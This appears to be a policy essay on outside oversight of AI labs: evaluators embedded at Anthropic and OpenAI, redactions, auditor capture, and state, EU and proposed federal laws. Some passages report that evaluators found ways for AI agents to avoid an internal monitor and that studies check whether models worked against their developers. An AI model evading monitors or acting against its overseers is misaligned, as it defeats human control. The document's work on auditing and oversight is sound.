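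Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). He then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo replies that this agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because Amodei accepted the diagnosis and went on building. That was a fair criticism in September. Anthropic made a real sacrifice in November when it decided to delay its next pretraining run, though there is no public evidence that Coxon's posts caused the decision.

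### What a public warning can show

Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike's similar warning on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 had about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that Coxon's timing helped, because public opinion had by then turned against data centres. He also describes an "availability cascade", where a claim becomes more believable because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread both true and false claims, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more likely to be right than Sharma.

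The number of public resignations doesn't show how many employees are worried. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff. If 1% of them think the lab is reckless and a tenth of those resign publicly in a given year, there are five public resignations. If half of them think so but only one in 500 of those resigns publicly, there are again five. Fear of retaliation, unvested shares and hope of changing things from within affect how many resign publicly.

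Coxon's motives matter less than critics suggest. Some complained that he had been at Anthropic for only a few months, and that the *Wall Street Journal* had an interview ready 18 minutes before his first post. Neither fact bears on what he said about OpenAI, where he had worked much longer. He left Anthropic two months before his first shares there would have vested, so he had little to gain from making its technology sound powerful, though he still owns shares in OpenAI.

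The replies from people who stayed are more informative because they know the work and have something to lose. Sceptics think talk of extinction is meant to advertise how powerful the products are, a suspicion that Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) also mentions. This might explain a vague warning from a chief executive, but it is a much worse explanation for why a safety researcher would tell customers and future shareholders that his company can't reliably align its products. Coxon's own answer, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), was that executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

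Marks says that senior staff are the most concerned. They may have become more worried as they learned more, or they may have been worried before they arrived, since many of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and early employees tend to be senior now. Other researchers in the field have similar fears. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI.

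These estimates are opinions about the future of AI, so they don't show whether staff at a particular lab leave the monitors on. A specific report is more useful for that than a general warning because somebody can check it. For example, an employee told an OpenAI director in a hallway about the unapproved Bing test, and this did more to expose a broken procedure than most open letters have.

A lab could also ask everyone. In one version of randomized response, a survey method that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, each employee privately tosses a coin before answering the question "Have you skipped a required safety step in the past six months?" Anyone who gets heads answers yes. Anyone who gets tails tells the truth. If a share $y$ of all the answers is yes, the share who really skipped a step is about

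$$2y - 1.$$

If 60% of 1,000 replies are yes, the estimate is 20%, give or take about six percentage points. No manager can tell which yes answers were confessions. Employees would still need to trust whoever collects the answers, so an outside group should run the survey and publish the results every year.

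## Outside checks on whether a lab keeps to its plan

An outside group could run that survey, but for now most of what the public knows about a lab's conduct comes from the lab's own reports. The lab chooses what to include and when to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

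### What labs have left out

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models. Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model, and that it would publish the documentation once the model was generally available. It published a short card about three weeks later, when anyone with a free Gemini account could already use the model.

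In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said it would not publish one because the model was "not a frontier model." OpenAI had a point, since it already sold more capable reasoning models and the 2023 promise covered only models beyond the frontier of the time. But GPT-4.1 was clearly better than GPT-4o at writing code, and OpenAI alone decided whether that improvement required a report.

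In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed some of its own lapses. It had finished one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its provisional tests. On some tests, standard techniques might have got slightly better performance from its models. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and said it had used the three days to improve the tests. It deserves some credit for the disclosure, but outsiders can't tell whether it left out worse lapses.

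The following May, Anthropic narrowed a security requirement eight days before first applying it to a model, Claude Opus 4. The requirement was part of ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. The new wording no longer required the company to protect the model's weights against "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic said it would still guard against other insiders and would strengthen these protections as it prepared for the next level. Because it made the change before the requirement applied, Anthropic did not break any rule.

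It is much harder to notice what a published report leaves out than to notice that a report is missing, as Google's and OpenAI's were. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the boost that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

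The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best estimate, so a law against false statements probably wouldn't have changed it. The public learned about the discrepancy only because someone outside the company had read both versions.

### How embedded evaluators work

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a team of these evaluators. He wants them to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess the training process as well as the finished models.

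Six employees of METR, a nonprofit, had started working at Anthropic by mid-October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, office space, and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have.

METR used to work with much less information. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the review's assumptions, and couldn't publish the answers. As late as October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on the company's internal report alone, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any passage, though Anthropic did neither. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto publication. It can still require redactions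 within categories agreed in advance, though it decides what falls into them. METR can tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a conclusion depends on it.

Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where government examiners sometimes work inside the banks they supervise. The two arrangements differ in most respects.

| | METR at Anthropic | Examiners at a large American bank |
|---|---|---|
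| Who they are | Staff of a nonprofit | Government employees |
| Access | What the company agreed to give | The bank's books and records, by law |
| Whom they report to | The public, through METR's reports | Their agency |
| What they publish | Their findings, minus redactions | Almost nothing about a particular bank |
| Who pays | Donors; labs supply free use of models | At some agencies, compulsory fees on banks |
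| Who can remove them | Anthropic | Their agency, but not the bank |
| If the company ignores them | They can say so in public | The agency can issue orders, fine the bank and remove executives |

METR's arrangement is better for the public in one way, because bank examiners' findings are normally secret. In the other rows, Anthropic's evaluators have less power than the comparison suggests.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will look at whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such attempts. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement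 learning run to date and set its own priorities within that run.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor in June, Apollo must find the logs or get OpenAI to confirm the story before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that refusal.

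Sam Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but thinks they fall short of that promise, because each group gets only the access its assessment requires. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers.

### What the evaluators have found

METR has criticized Anthropic's reasoning several times while agreeing with its conclusions. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied that the report didn't adequately support this. The argument relied on an employee survey that had a small sample, coarse answer options and a poor framing, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no." METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed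 with the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But it thought the mid-July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A disagreement about a threshold is more serious than a miscounted survey answer, because crossing the threshold sets off the rest of a safety framework.

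The public can check less of this evidence than it could before. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined five redactions in another Anthropic risk report and thought that disclosing any of them would have harmed the company somewhat without helping the public understand the risk much better. By November, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers.

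That is a legitimate reason, because an evaluator who helped rivals catch up would make the race worse. Unfortunately, the most important question for pacing AI development is how fast AI is improving itself, and the answer consists largely of trade secrets. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so readers have to trust METR's judgment where reasonable people could differ.

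In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should investigate like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. She works at METR but gives her own opinion. She thinks companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, so an evaluator who only certifies that a lab is safe would be certifying a guess. Publishing the evidence would let other labs copy what works, let outside scientists join the debate about standards, and let everyone see which evaluators are good.

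The clearest case of outsiders changing a lab's conduct is at OpenAI. For three weeks, researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began. A review of OpenAI's written policy wouldn't have revealed this, because the problem was in the company's practice. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

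### The risk of capture

An evaluator is captured when it starts to serve the company it is supposed to check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question in the title with a flat no, for several reasons:

- METR itself says that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.
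- METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- METR refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, which is worth millions of dollars.
- Some of METR's money has come indirectly from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.
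- Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

The last point seems the strongest. METR might have no conflicts of interest and still soften a report to avoid losing its access.

The argument that six evaluators are too few for a lab with a little over 5,000 employees is weaker than it looks. That is about one evaluator for every 830 employees. In 2012 JPMorgan had about 65 resident examiners from its main federal regulator and roughly 260,000 employees, or one examiner for every 4,000. However, bank examiners can rely on accounting rules and decades of practice, while METR is still developing its methods as it works.

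Money is also less of a problem than it was. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so it could survive if a lab stopped working with it. METR openly states that it still accepts free access and tokens from several companies.

METR's published criticism is evidence against the harshest version of Gyges's argument, since a captured evaluator would have had little reason to mention the miscounted survey answer. But METR has so far ended up agreeing with Anthropic that the risk was low. That agreement could mean the risk really was low, or that METR was too timid to say otherwise. METR's independence won't be fully tested until it thinks a model is too dangerous and Anthropic wants to continue.

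Banking shows that giving supervisors legal powers doesn't prevent capture either. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. He found that examiners deferred too much to the banks, and one employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks. The problem was different at Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners saw the weaknesses but nobody forced the bank to fix them. When it failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

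The best evidence on how to keep inspectors honest comes from an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013). Normally, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

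Measuring smoke is easier than judging whether a model is scheming, so the size of the effect may be different for AI labs. But labs could copy the design. Each would pay into a common fund, a government body would assign the evaluators, and a second group would repeat some of the evaluations.

Anthropic's next big arrangement looks more like the old system in Gujarat. The company chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping clients deploy AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's criterion that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they evaluate.

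Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. It has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

Deep access also creates a security risk, because a small nonprofit that knows a lab's secrets becomes an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key and used it to run up charges on public AI models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

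### What the law compels

In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic argued that governments needed to enforce the transparency of labs' safety plans. Three American states and the European Union now do so to some extent.

California's Senate Bill 53 applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and make no materially false statements about how they are carrying out the framework. Although the law covers conduct, officials can easily check only whether the framework exists. They would learn of a breach mainly from an incident, a whistleblower or the press.

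New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and the same revenue threshold, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A specialist office will probably read the filings more carefully than a general prosecutor would, although its review still starts from what the companies send it.

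Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Amodei suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move slowly, and the Illinois timetable is consistent with that view. How much the audits reveal will depend on whether auditors examine logs and interview engineers or mainly compare documents.

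**The European Union.** The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest into how a company runs itself. A company that signs its chapter on safety and security agrees to:

- define who is responsible for managing severe risks at every level, from the board down, including who oversees the work and who independently checks it
- give those people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power
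- promote a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions and the people who assess risks have enough independence to be honest

For the last of these, the code suggests looking at anonymous surveys that ask whether staff feel able to raise concerns and know how to do so. These duties govern conduct, but "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. For example, OpenAI could have argued that its Superalignment team had appropriate computing power in 2023, and the team's leader would have disagreed.

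Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The EU's AI Act binds all five companies whether or not they signed, and following the code is one way to show compliance. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

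The European Commission can fine a large AI company far more than California or New York can. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eleven minutes. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's annual revenue were four times its second-quarter revenue, its maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion.

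Suppose, for illustration, that a lab could gain $1 billion by skipping a promised safeguard. A single $1 million fine wouldn't deter the lab even if it were certain to be caught. The maximum European fine would deter it only if the lab thought it had at least a 72% chance of paying. State prosecutors could charge several violations at once, and the embarrassment might hurt the lab more than the fine. Even so, the American fines are too small to matter much to a company of this size.

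A more basic weakness of all these laws is that a company largely writes the rules it must follow. Mowshowitz reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, the AI safety campaigner, that Anthropic was the first lab to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. According to Calvin, this document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. If only the weaker document is legally binding, a lab can abandon the stronger one without breaking any law, and the public may not realize which promises a court would enforce.

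### Proposals for a federal law

At the end of November, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, must test the models and audit the companies.
3. Every frontier lab must host embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors faster than people can keep control of them.
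5. The law must pace the frontier. Ortutay quotes Amodei as wanting to block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve correspondingly.

The first principle mostly produces documents. The second and third would test a lab's conduct, and without them nobody could tell whether the lab was obeying the fourth and fifth. This would make Anthropic's voluntary arrangement one that a lab couldn't cancel, which answers Gyges's most serious objection.

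Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he adds that complying with a safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. Because the state fines are so small, lawsuits may well be the larger deterrent.

These positions are stricter than those in a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which leaked in October. The Next Web reported that under the draft, evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Calvin objected that it set an enormously high bar for blocking a dangerous model and seemed designed to stop states from doing so themselves. Mowshowitz thought it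 was stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act, the bill it was based on, and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than no bill, because of the state laws it would have displaced.

Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the draft better. The November essay suggests that the criticism worked, or that the draft never reflected what he wanted. But an essay commits Anthropic to very little. The text it next supports in Congress will be better evidence of its position, and it should be easy to check whether that text requires licensed evaluators and leaves state laws intact.

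### Paperwork and large firms

Critics often object that compulsory checks produce paperwork instead of safety and favour companies big enough to afford it. There is some evidence for this from corporate accounting. After the Enron scandal, Congress tightened the rules for auditing public companies. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office found that the smallest public companies were paying a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the largest paid 13 cents.

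The state laws reduce this problem by reserving their strictest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. If an audit cost $5 million, another invented figure, it would equal 1% of revenue for a company at the threshold and about 0.01% for Anthropic. The cost would put the smaller company at a real disadvantage, but it would hardly cripple a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

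The threshold creates a different problem, because how dangerous a model is doesn't depend on its developer's sales. Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing. If it built the most capable model and kept it in-house, it would be exempt from the audits meant for Anthropic and OpenAI. A threshold based on computing power or research spending would make more sense.

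Large firms may gain more from shaping the rules than from being able to absorb the costs. Anthropic drafted a bill, chose its evaluators and is helping to pay for a new evaluation business at Accenture. If evaluators develop their methods on Anthropic's systems, a rival that works differently may find it harder to pass. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that reviewers' inconsistent methods already make results hard to compare. Common standards would help, as long as no single lab writes them.

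The worry about paperwork is justified if outside checks stop at documents, because a lab can satisfy most of California's law with careful drafting and legal advice. That is a reason to check behaviour directly, which can also take less paperwork. For example, to test OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms, an embedded evaluator could get one executive's permission to set off a realistic alarm on an ordinary weeknight, then time how long the flagged activity keeps running.
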